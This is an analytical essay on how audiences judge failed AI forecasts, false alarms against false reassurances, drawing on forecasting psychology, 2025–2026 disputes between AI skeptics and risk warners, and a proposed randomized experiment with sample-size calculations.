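People judge a forecast mainly by whether the event it named happened, and give much less weight to the probability attached. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) showed this in seven experiments. In the first, 112 Americans read that a fellow student had predicted a football game between universities A and B, which B won. Half read that the student had given B a 30% chance of winning, and half that the student had given A a 70% chance. These are the same forecast, with a Brier score of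 0.49, but 52% of people called the "A, 70%" version wrong, compared with 21% for "B, 30%". On a nine-point accuracy scale, "A, 70%" averaged 3.34 and "B, 30%" averaged 4.91, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

The result appeared again in a Beijing laboratory, where accuracy ratings differed by 1.02 standard deviations, and with a story about an election, where they differed by 0.96. It appeared even among people who saw both versions and agreed that they were logically equivalent. Yeung chose stories in which readers had no reason to prefer either outcome, but most people who follow arguments about AI do have a preference.

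How credible a forecaster seems once the outcome is known can also depend on whether the forecast used words or a percentage. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 Americans and Canadians, participants imagined acting on a financial adviser's forecast about a stock and then learning what the stock did. Some advisers called a large rise "unlikely", while others gave it "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). When the stock rose, participants found the advisers who gave a number more credible, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When it fell, they found those who said "unlikely" more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46. For high probabilities, saying "likely" or giving a percentage made no difference to credibility.

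The most likely explanation is that people grade the advice they think they heard. "Unlikely" sounds like "don't buy", while "a 20% chance" could be taken as advice to buy or not to buy. In the second experiment, people took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance on average, so they weren't punishing it for implying a very small number. Once the researchers accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it proved right, the forecast's numerical error had almost no relation to credibility. In the first experiment, the adviser who gave a 20% chance had about the same credibility whether the stock rose or fell.

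Together, these results suggest how an audience would react to two versions of one forecast about an AI disaster. Both versions would get a Brier score of 0.81 if the disaster happened and 0.01 if it didn't.

| Wording | If the disaster happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "A 10% chance of a disaster" | Seems less wrong | Seems less right |
| "A 90% chance of no disaster" | Seems more wrong | Seems more right |

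Someone who warns of a 10% risk is likely to get some blame for a false alarm after each year that nothing happens, even though they said that was much more likely. A skeptic who says "AI won't do this" gets the most credit while that holds and loses the most when it turns out to be wrong. Skeptics could limit that loss by saying "there's a 10% chance that it will," but few do, perhaps because a small percentage sounds weak until the event happens.

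### Near misses and wild misses

A Brier score for a dated forecast doesn't measure how late the event was, though a careful reader would want to know whether the forecaster was off by months or by decades. Lay people seem to care less about the size of an error than one might expect. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of forecasts that give a single number. In one, about 250 people imagined predicting how many spotted petals a flower would have and rated, on a nine-point scale, how happy they would be with their performance. Being off by one rather than exactly right lowered the rating by 2.30 points, and no further step lowered it by more than 0.95. When the prediction was about the roll of a die, the first step lowered the rating by 5.25 points and no later step lowered it by more than 0.20. Dietvorst said in INFORMS's *People Care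 More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) that "for many people, the goal of prediction is to be right."

These ratings measure satisfaction with a prediction, and trust in a forecaster may follow a different pattern. If it follows the same one, the forecasters who were furthest off benefit most. An audience that ignores the size of errors would treat McLau, whose prediction about a Millennium Prize problem was months too early, no better than the surveyed AI researchers, whose predictions were decades too late.

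The same preference can make people who publish dates look like they raise false alarms. In another of Dietvorst's studies, 61% of participants chose a model that predicted the single most likely outcome over models that predicted the median or the average. But the most likely year for an AI milestone is often earlier than the median year, because delays can be very long and the milestone can't arrive before today. When it is, a forecaster who gives the public the most likely year will be too early more than half the time. *AI 2027* is roughly in this position, since its scenario's dates were earlier than its writers' median dates.

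People can also judge a forecast by whether it got the category right rather than by how close it came, which can help a forecaster who was slightly early. In an experiment with 164 people, one pundit predicted that Smith would win an election by nine points, and another predicted that Jones would win by one. Smith won by three. The second pundit was closer, off by four points instead of six, but people rated the first one higher, by 0.58 standard deviations. In a test with 443 people, the preference weakened when the forecasts were for the score at halftime, when being ahead matters less. Judging forecasts this way isn't a very good way to choose forecasters. In a simulation based on professional football forecasts, those who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who had come closer on the margin.

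How audiences score a forecast about AI depends largely on whether they judge the capability or the date. If they ask whether AI can do original mathematics, Schmidt was right and Marcus and Davis were wrong, and an error of a few months hardly matters. If they ask whether it happened by the date he gave, a forecaster who was one month late was wrong too. Risk warners and others who expect fast progress should want audiences to judge the capability, and skeptics should want them to judge the date, at least while AI keeps reaching milestones a little late.

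### Forecasts that sound like wishes

People also treat a forecast as a clue to what the forecaster wants. Stavrova (2019), in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, told 296 Dutch students about a legal expert who predicted the result of a referendum on a surveillance law. The forecast stated no opinion about the law. Students told that the expert expected the law to take effect rated the expert's own support for it at 5.76 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.64 among those told the opposite, a difference of 1.30 standard deviations. They also rated the expert as more right-wing, by 0.46 standard deviations.

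A second experiment, with 198 Americans and 28 short forecasts, found a smaller average effect of 0.52. People were most likely to infer that a forecaster wanted the outcome when it was one that some people want and others don't, such as the success of a political party, and less likely when nearly everyone would welcome or dread it. So listeners should be fairly unlikely to suspect that someone who warns of human extinction hopes for it. Progress in AI is more divisive, so a skeptic who says it will stall may seem to want that, as may a company leader who says it will speed up. If the forecast then fails, listeners may blame wishful thinking, which gives them a reason to distrust the next forecast as well. Stavrova didn't test this last step.

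Forecasting against one's own side can also make a person seem disloyal. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Stavrova describes an experiment about Jack, a loyal supporter of a fictitious party. When Jack said the party's chances were slim, readers doubted his loyalty. Other people who warn about AI risk could react the same way to a safety researcher who says the danger is still far off, and other skeptics could do so to a skeptic who admits the latest model is impressive. Both would then have a reason to keep quiet about the evidence that might correct their own side's errors.

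Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the trade‐off between confidence and optimism*, found that forecasters overestimated how much the people judging them prefer optimism to confidence, and may give up accuracy for no benefit. A commentator who softens a grim forecast about AI to stay likable could be making that mistake.

In the table, "direct" means that the evidence comes from disputes about AI, and "analogy" that it comes from experiments on other subjects.

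| Mechanism | Whom it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Risk warners indefinitely; skeptics until AI seems to do what they ruled out | Direct, from individual claims |
| A wide range of dates | Anyone who gives one | Analogy: floods and eruptions |
| Moved criteria | Mostly skeptics about ability; sometimes risk warners who stretch what counts as an incident | Direct, but anecdotal |
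| No traceable victim | Skeptics who were wrong about ability, though not anyone who called a deadly system safe | Mostly inference |
| High percentages seem more competent | Whoever names the event they expect; hurts risk warners who give a small chance of catastrophe | Analogy: sports, stocks and publishing |
| Grading by the event named | Skeptics who said "a 10% chance that it will"; hurts risk warners who said the same and saw nothing happen | Analogy: sports, elections and stocks |
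| Small and large errors seem alike | Forecasters who were decades off, so far mostly people who expected slow progress | Analogy: petals and dice |
| Grading by category | Forecasters who were right about what would happen and slightly wrong about when | Analogy: elections and sports |
| Forecasts read as wishes | Risk warners who predict plain disasters; hurts skeptics and company leaders | Analogy: a referendum and 28 short forecasts |

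## What happened to the standing of AI skeptics and risk warners

Between August 2025 and November 2026, opinion seems to have turned against people who warn about AI risk and then partly back in their favor. A disappointing model made their warnings look foolish, and a year later a run of mathematical results embarrassed the skeptics. Most of the evidence is what officials and commentators said about each other. The few numbers are rough audience figures, which can rise while trust falls.

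### Officials after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had likened it to "a PhD-level expert" in every topic. It got top benchmark scores, but many people felt it was a step backward in everyday use, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an MIT Technology Review article. On August 9, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

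David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that "doomers" had wrongly predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces his argument in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

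Neither adviser was responding to a forecast whose deadline had passed. No company had pulled away by August 2025, but that was weak evidence about 2027, when the *AI 2027* scenario has AI taking over AI research. Sacks admitted that the situation "could change". Only Altman's promise had clearly failed, so risk warners seem to have lost credibility partly because a company had exaggerated. Similarly, in the experiments by Dawson and colleagues, an error by one source often reduced trust in others.

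Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blamed the botched launch on the model's name. OpenAI was planning bigger models and could have saved "GPT-5" for one of them. The article predicted that policymakers would adopt the popular story of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for very capable AI. It was written soon after the launch and did not measure what policymakers thought.

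The MIT Technology Review article drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and described them as "on the back foot" but undeterred. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said AI policy seemed to be getting worse, and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Most interviewees now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

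People warning about AI risk still had influence in some places. Obsolete also mentions California's new AI safety law, the European Union's AI Act and fresh interest from some members of Congress, although the people interviewed feared that Washington's reaction would endanger this progress. Geoffrey Hinton said that he and Eric Schmidt had recently explained the dangers to the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, and that the secretary understood them.

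Even in the White House, it is hard to tell whether warnings about AI lost credibility and policy changed as a result, or whether officials' policy goals shaped how they talked about credibility. Fortune (2025) placed Sacks between Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei in the argument over AI's future. But Fortune (2026) describes President Trump's approach to AI as deregulatory, and Sacks was still attacking the "doomer" mindset in January 2026. An official who wants light regulation has a reason to call warnings discredited at every opportunity.

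### Whether risk warners cried wolf

Before GPT-5, critics had accused people who warned about AI risks of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said on a conference panel that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world didn't end. This was his impression as an experienced reporter, and he gave no figures for how many people felt that way.

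Defenders of the safety movement reply that the accusers almost never quote a failed prediction. The accusers often criticize the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and the short statement on the risk of extinction that many researchers signed that year, but neither gives a date for a disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans was five to 20 years away, so nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043. One defender asked on Twitter for specific warnings of catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met their own high bar. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were probably sympathetic to the movement.

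That search can't have been complete, because Musk's 2014 warning had a ten-year limit, which had passed. Still, if dated false alarms about AI catastrophe are as rare as the defenders believe, some critics are penalizing risk warners for errors they didn't make. This would be the reverse of what happens with tornado warnings, where residents remember far fewer false alarms than forecasters issued.

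Defenders of the AI safety movement concede that some safety groups helped make it look alarmist by proposing strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless. A small chance of a terrible outcome can justify precautions, so calling for regulation isn't the same as predicting harm. But people who hear that a model needs strict controls, and then see nothing go wrong, may remember a false alarm anyway. One defender accepts that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by about 2035.

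Marcus complains of nearly the opposite, that officials believed too much of what they heard. He argues that by insisting language models would soon change the world, risk warners gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation. In his account, when Amodei resisted letting the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a weaker contract. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for Hegseth's aggression. He also worries about "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive", but he expects that penalty in the future and thinks the warnings so far have been too persuasive.

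Sacks and Marcus could both be partly right. An official might believe that AI will be extremely powerful, doubt that it will be dangerous, and conclude that the United States should build it faster. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) attributes similar reasoning to the administration, in which slowing down is itself a danger because American leadership in technology is a matter of national security. Risk warners may therefore have gained credibility about AI's abilities while losing it about AI's harms with the same officials.

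### What changed in 2026

By September 2026, critics were complaining that risk warners were getting too much attention. After a 27-year-old who had spent four months at Anthropic quit over what he saw as an existential risk, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) accused the press of an obsession with doomsday that hid the decay of public-interest regulation. On the same day, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objected that talk of an apocalypse distracts from data centers and AI weapons. The political commentator Charlie Sykes was more receptive and suggested in *Begun the AI Wars Have* (2026) that warnings of human extinction "deserve some attention".

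Bode and Lennard helped keep the warnings in the news while urging readers to worry about something else. A researcher who counted articles mentioning extinction would treat their criticism as a gain for risk warners unless they also coded whether each article agreed with the warnings.

Forecasters' views shifted in November. After three months inside Anthropic, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions from people who were revising their forecasts, including Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who thought that AIs might take over within six to 12 months. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) brought a similar warning to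 the defense audience of Defense One, reporting that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

After METR's findings, Krishnan's "effectively proven wrong" looks premature at best. Those findings don't undermine Sacks's observation about competition, since faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that one company has left the others behind. Risk warners' record improved in 2026 mainly on their predictions of what AI would be able to do, and the harms they predict have not arrived.

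Some skeptics now credit the risk warners for their forecasts. Dan Williams, who calls his own position "responsible" skepticism, writes that the forecasting record on AI's capabilities seems to favor "the crazy AI people" over many of their critics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning an Olympiad gold medal, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Williams still doubts that superintelligence will arrive and transform the world within a few years, and he trusts the risk warners more on the direction of progress than on its speed and scale.

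Others think the correction has gone too far. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but soon became less comfortable with that position. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, had put the chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. Its findings should not change the mind of someone who expects progress to stall before it spreads to other fields.

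### Marcus and the mathematics results

The disappointment that hurt risk warners in 2025 helped Marcus. The New Yorker interviewed him about GPT-5. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins presented Marcus's view that AI wasn't getting much better as "what many have been coming to suspect". Marcus had been making similar criticisms for years, and journalists now had news that seemed to prove him right.

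AI's mathematical results in 2026 made Marcus's position more awkward. On October 6, OpenAI released a wide range of new results from an unreleased model. Marcus responded hurriedly the next day in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), complaining that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked or how often it failed. He wrote that it could be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of synthetic data and proof-checking software that would not help outside mathematics.

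In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but also compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, which many people wrongly expected to change the world. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it relied on a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics, which has no equivalent in medicine or business.

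These are sensible reasons not to assume that AI will do as well in other fields. But Marcus also claimed that the proof confirmed his 2024 prediction that methods based on formal verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Neither post mentions that he and Davis had called the prospect of AI-based world-class mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". Readers who saw only these posts could reasonably conclude that his forecasts had been correct.

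His followers seemed satisfied. An early comment on the October post dismissed the results as "AI slop", and one on the November post questioned whether a proof that nobody can understand is a solution. These comments came within minutes or hours, probably from some of his keenest readers, so they are poor evidence of how anyone else reacted.

There are signs that Marcus's 2022 essay has hurt his standing among other skeptics. Williams says that a responsible skeptic doesn't confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", and links those words to the essay. He seems to want readers to judge his own doubts separately from a forecast that now looks wrong. This is the clearest observed harm to Marcus's standing, but it comes from one writer and doesn't show how many people now ignore him.

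Freddie deBoer, another skeptic, thinks skeptics never had much media attention to lose. He writes in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that "the maximalist position has won the news cycle" and that the podcast hosts Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson had invited AI maximalists but no AI skeptics. Anyone could check the claim about guests against the guest lists. Even if it is right, it is evidence of a credibility penalty only if the hosts invited skeptics before a failed forecast and stopped afterwards. Bode, who dislikes the doomsday coverage, also thinks the press favors the side he disagrees with, which is a reason to count guests and articles before accepting either impression.

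Professional recognition is no clearer a measure of standing. MIT Technology Review's package of articles questioning AI hype was a finalist for a journalism prize, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*. But the package also included the sympathetic interviews with risk warners, so the honor doesn't show that either group gained standing.

### How Zitron's readers defend him

Zitron has a worse record than Marcus, but he has many devoted readers. Luu read every major discussion of Zitron that turned up on two programmers' forums, along with others elsewhere, and found a handful of recurring defenses. One is that Zitron was merely early. That could still be true of his forecast that AI companies will collapse, but not of his repeated claims that models had stopped improving, because they improved between 2023 and 2026, whatever happens later.

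Readers also commonly reply by asking about all the people who hyped AI and were wrong. Luu answers that Zitron would be just as wrong if those people had never existed. That settles whether Zitron was accurate, but the readers may have a fair point about penalties. If an audience stops listening to Zitron after a bad forecast but keeps listening to company leaders after theirs, it is treating the two unequally, however bad Zitron's forecasts are.

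Others complained that critics attack Zitron's style and never his arguments, often in threads where someone had already listed his errors. After publishing the review, Luu heard from readers who insisted that models hadn't improved since 2023 or 2024. These readers can't penalize Zitron for an error they don't believe he made. Several wrongly accused Luu of working for Nvidia, which would have given them a reason to dismiss the criticism without reading it.

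Reactions to Zitron varied by site. Programmers who use AI argued about him, but the top comments under a video in which an interviewer challenged him all took his side. Reddit users report that moderators of the forum devoted to his work ban people who post evidence that AI has improved. If so, a survey of that forum would find high trust in him partly because the moderators had removed his doubters.

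In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says people dislike him because emotionally repressed critics resent his openness, establishment writers think he hasn't earned his place, and his thoroughness makes others look bad. He does not list failed predictions as a reason in the quoted passages. Elsewhere he has made small concessions, admitting in mid-2026 that models had improved to a limited extent. He also wrote that attaching dates to forecasts wasn't very useful, but added that he stood by the forecast in question.

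Specialists have reasons to distrust Zitron that are unrelated to his forecasts. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue and found that Zitron had counted the first ten days of March twice, omitted the first ten days of February and treated two autumn months as one. Once Lee corrected these mistakes, the apparent discrepancy in Anthropic's figures disappeared. An accountant might cancel a subscription because of such errors, and nobody could tell from the cancellation alone whether a failed forecast had also played a part.

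It is also unclear how many readers Zitron has. Luu's own blog had about 610,000 unique visitors in a month, including an unknown number of bots, and Luu's rough guess is that Zitron's traffic is within a factor of ten of that. At the top of that range, Zitron would have 6.1 million visitors. If four in five were bots, about 1.2 million people would remain, close to the number of subscribers to The Economist. A single month's traffic also couldn't show whether his audience grew or shrank after a failed forecast.

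### Paul Ehrlich's long career

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned of overpopulation, shows that a person can keep raising alarms for decades after the first ones fail. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's food production soared instead. On the first Earth Day, in 1970, he said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct in ten years. A year later he said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

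Luu, who draws on Ehrlich's Wikipedia entry, had expected Ehrlich to argue that his warnings had helped prevent the disaster. Ehrlich published *The Population Explosion* in 1990, said in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", and kept warning of a population crisis until shortly before his death in 2026. When asked about England, he conceded that he would have lost the bet, but said the country was having all kinds of problems.

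Ehrlich's reputation did suffer. Critics routinely cite his failed predictions, and the journalist Dan Gardner argued that his refusal to acknowledge obvious errors made his current thinking suspect. He kept a publisher and an audience for 50 years, but some of his fame may come from having been wrong, and it doesn't mean that demographers trusted him throughout that time.

The stakes were also higher than for most forecasts about AI. Ehrlich supported cutting off food aid to countries he considered hopeless, including India. If governments had followed that advice, many people would almost certainly have starved because of a false alarm. If audiences penalized false alarms in proportion to the harm they could do, Ehrlich should have had trouble finding a platform after about 1980.

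He is a poor guide to the typical penalty, though, because Luu looked him up as a well-known forecaster of catastrophes that never came, and someone who had lost his audience early would probably not be well known. Other people must have predicted famine in 1968 and lost their audiences when they were wrong, and few readers today would recognize their names. The same survivorship problem affects Marcus and Zitron, since a skeptic that everyone stopped reading in 2024 would not have attracted a detailed review in 2026.

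### People who changed their minds

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was taken aback by how much of it concerned AI. He argued in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people who could be helping the world's poorest. In 2026 he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss the subject.

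He attributes his mistake to assuming that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and to distrusting any argument that required a lot of imagination. He now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago "much, much more", although he calls this a blunt heuristic. He names Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Actual spending was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

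This is the most explicit case of someone moving trust from one camp to another because of a forecasting record. But most of the successes Matthews cites concern money and what AI can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions like these and people's views about human survival. Matthews also now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, so his colleagues are more likely to welcome his admission than to punish it.

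The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had more standing to lose because he was already on Time's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, as Triggernometry noted when it interviewed him. He had told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and for a year and a half he had argued that AI's weakness at learning limited its usefulness. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027.

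*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a follow-up, describes the many objections Patel received. One reader who used AI every day at work asked whether Patel had a real job, because the reader was seeing nothing like what he described. That reader was attacking the new forecast, not punishing Patel for the old one. The old forecast hadn't failed when Patel revised it, since its 2040 deadline is still 14 years away, so his experience can't show how audiences treat people who admit a failed prediction.

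Commentators can also lose standing before anyone knows who was right. Matthews says most of the effective altruists he knew thought his Vox article was very bad, at a time when nobody could check whether AI would matter. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many people accused Todd of buying into company hype, treating the forecast as a false alarm before it could be tested. Eighteen months later, Todd concluded that the article had underestimated progress.

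### Which comparisons the cases allow

Like counts on saved copies of Marcus's posts do not show that the mathematics results halved his support, because the copies were made at different stages. The copy of his October post shows 71 likes an hour or two after readers began commenting, while the copy of his November post shows 33 after only about ten minutes.

A larger problem is that growing interest in AI can hide a credibility penalty. Suppose a skeptic's newsletter grows from 100,000 to 150,000 subscribers after a failed forecast, while the total audience for AI commentary doubles. The newsletter has gained subscribers, but it has 50,000 fewer than if it had grown as fast as the total audience. Some of that shortfall could be a credibility penalty, and some could reflect new readers who prefer other subjects or styles.

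The table sorts the cases by audience. A failed alarm here includes one that people only thought had failed, as after GPT-5.

| Audience | After an alarm seemed to fail | After a reassurance failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Sacks and Krishnan dismissed warnings of imminent AGI | No case observed | Their own statements, from officials who favored light regulation |
| Press | Journalists turned to Marcus after GPT-5 | Extinction warnings got heavy coverage in late 2026 | Individual articles and writers' impressions |
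| Followers | Ehrlich kept an audience for about 50 years | Zitron's and Marcus's readers defended them | Online comments and one long career |
| Fellow commentators | Gardner called Ehrlich's thinking suspect | Williams kept his distance from the "wall" forecast; Matthews came to trust risk warners more | Individual testimony |

It is safest to compare how different audiences judge the same person, because they are all judging the same record. Zitron's followers forgave errors that made many specialists stop reading him, and Marcus seems to have kept his commenters while embarrassing at least one fellow skeptic. An error's effect on someone's standing may therefore depend more on the audience than on whether the error was a false alarm or a false reassurance.

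Comparing the two camps within one audience is harder. The press gave more room to skeptics after GPT-5 and more to risk warners a year later, which suggests that journalists follow the latest news more than anyone's long-term record. But the first shift followed a disappointing product, and the second followed a solution to a famous mathematical problem. Even if someone had measured both shifts, the events are so different that comparing them would show little about how heavily audiences penalize false reassurance relative to false alarms.

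## How to measure the two penalties on one scale

Real commentators who were wrong about AI differ in fame, politics and subject as well as in the kind of error they made. An experimenter can remove those differences by inventing a commentator. Readers rate a fictitious columnist, learn that she warned of something or ruled it out and whether she was right, and then rate her again. The experimenter assigns the stories at random, so differences between the groups' final ratings should come from the stories.

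No published or preregistered experiment seems to have done this for predictions about AI. In the nearest one, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried, and nobody in the study learned that a forecast had failed. The 2026 deadline has almost passed, so the researchers could ask the 2026 group what they now think of experts who make such forecasts. But the survey ran in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, and few participants are likely to remember the forecast.

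The false-reassurance half of the design exists in health research. In *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues), 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, which later evidence overturned. The study had no group that read about a false alarm.

### One forecast with four endings

The best template is a pair of experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), in which people judged a financial adviser's stock forecast. An AI version could begin by introducing Dana Reyes, who has studied AI for 15 years and writes a weekly column. Everyone reads one of her columns about how factories make computer chips and rates her. Then each reader gets one of these four stories about an imaginary city.

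| | Reyes warns | Reyes reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 90% chance that by the end of the year an AI will be able to break into the city's payment system without human help." | "There is a 90% chance that by the end of the year no AI will be able to break into the city's payment system without human help." |
| What the city does | Pays $2 million for protection | Buys no protection |
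| Ending if AI gains the ability | Hit: an AI attacks in December and the protection stops it | False reassurance: an AI attacks in December and steals $4 million |
| Ending if it doesn't | False alarm: no AI can break in, and the protection was unnecessary | All clear: no AI can break in, and the city has saved its money |

The expertise, deadline and confidence are the same throughout. Both forecasts name the outcome Reyes expects and give it a 90% chance, because lay readers judge a 10% chance that something will happen differently from a 90% chance that it won't.

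The consequences are harder to match. Each error leaves the city $2 million worse off than correct advice would have. The false alarm wastes $2 million on protection, and the false reassurance leads to a $4 million theft that $2 million of protection would have prevented. A reader who looks only at the total cost will still think the second error was twice as bad. Cutting the theft to $2 million would equalize the totals, but then a correct warning would save the city nothing. So the researchers should ask readers at the end how serious the mistake was. If they rate the false reassurance as more serious, the stakes may explain part of any extra penalty it receives.

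Dawson and colleagues have three suitable questions for the ratings: how much people trust the source overall, how accurate they think it generally is, and how likely they are to use it. Collins and Mandel also asked how accurate the forecast was, which is less suitable here because readers would partly be repeating the ending. It would be useful to ask separately whether Reyes made an honest mistake or was misleading people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a similar pair of questions, about whether an adviser's incorrect statements came from error or from instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

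### The estimate and a flaw in it

The estimate is the trust that the reassurer loses by being wrong minus the trust that the warner loses by being wrong:

D = (all clear − false reassurance) − (hit − false alarm)

Each term is a group's average final rating. Suppose the averages on a seven-point scale are 5.0 for the all clear, 4.0 for the false reassurance, 5.0 for the hit and 4.5 for the false alarm. The reassurer loses 1.0, the warner loses 0.5, and D is 0.5. The penalty ratio is 2, but D is safer to report because it still makes sense when a false alarm leaves trust unchanged or raises it.

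A "loss" is how much lower audiences rate a commentator for being wrong than for being right, so it includes credit the commentator failed to earn. The warner's loss would have been negative in the nuclear-plant experiment by Eiser and White, where an openly admitted false alarm raised trust more than an openly reported correct alarm. Adding two groups who read the forecast but never learn the outcome would separate lost credit from blame.

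The estimate is also flawed because the hit and the false reassurance both happen in the world where AI gains the ability, while the other two endings happen in the world where it doesn't. If news of an AI attack makes people trust every AI commentator a little less, D will be positive even when readers penalize both errors equally.

Suppose each error lowers a commentator's score by 0.5 points, and the attack lowers every commentator's score by another 0.25, whether they were right or wrong. The all clear stays at 5.0 and the false alarm at 4.5, but the hit falls to 4.75 and the false reassurance to 4.25. The reassurer now appears to lose 0.75 for being wrong and the warner 0.25. D is 0.5, as in the first example, even though the penalties are now equal.

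To find out how much of D comes from the news, the researchers can add two groups who rate Reyes before and after reading the news. One group reads that an AI broke into the system, and the other reads that it did not. Neither group sees a forecast from her between the ratings. If the attack lowers her rating by 0.25 in these groups, the researchers should subtract twice that amount, 0.5, from D. Without this check, what looks like an unequal penalty could be the effect of bad news on readers' mood.

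### How many readers it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a D of 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation (σ) is the typical spread of readers' ratings within a group. With n readers in each group, each group average has a variance of σ²/n. D combines four of these averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n.

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual 5% two-sided test, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

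0.2σ = 2.8 × 2σ/√n
√n = 5.6/0.2 = 28
n = 784

Four groups of 784 make 3,136 readers. The standard formula for comparing two groups, given in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, gives 392 readers per group. D needs twice as many per group because it combines the noise from four averages instead of two.

Adjusting for each reader's first rating of Reyes can reduce the required number of readers, because it removes much of the variation caused by some readers rating everyone generously. The adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the first and final ratings. If ρ is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, which reduces the requirement from 784 readers per group to about 400, or 1,600 in all.

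Subtracting the first rating from the final one is less efficient. Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, show that the required sample size depends on how the ratings are analysed. Subtraction multiplies it by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two ratings, so it increases the required sample size when ρ is below 0.5.

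| Correlation between first and final ratings | Readers per group, subtracting the first rating | Readers per group, adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,098 | 713 |
| 0.5 | 784 | 588 |
| 0.7 | 470 | 400 |

The 0.7 is an assumption that a pilot study should test. Collins and Mandel chose not to ask for a rating before revealing the outcome, arguing that people who have read only a brief scenario have little basis for one. If readers put Reyes in the middle of the scale because they know nothing about her, their first ratings will predict very little. The chip column gives them something to judge, but it may not be enough.

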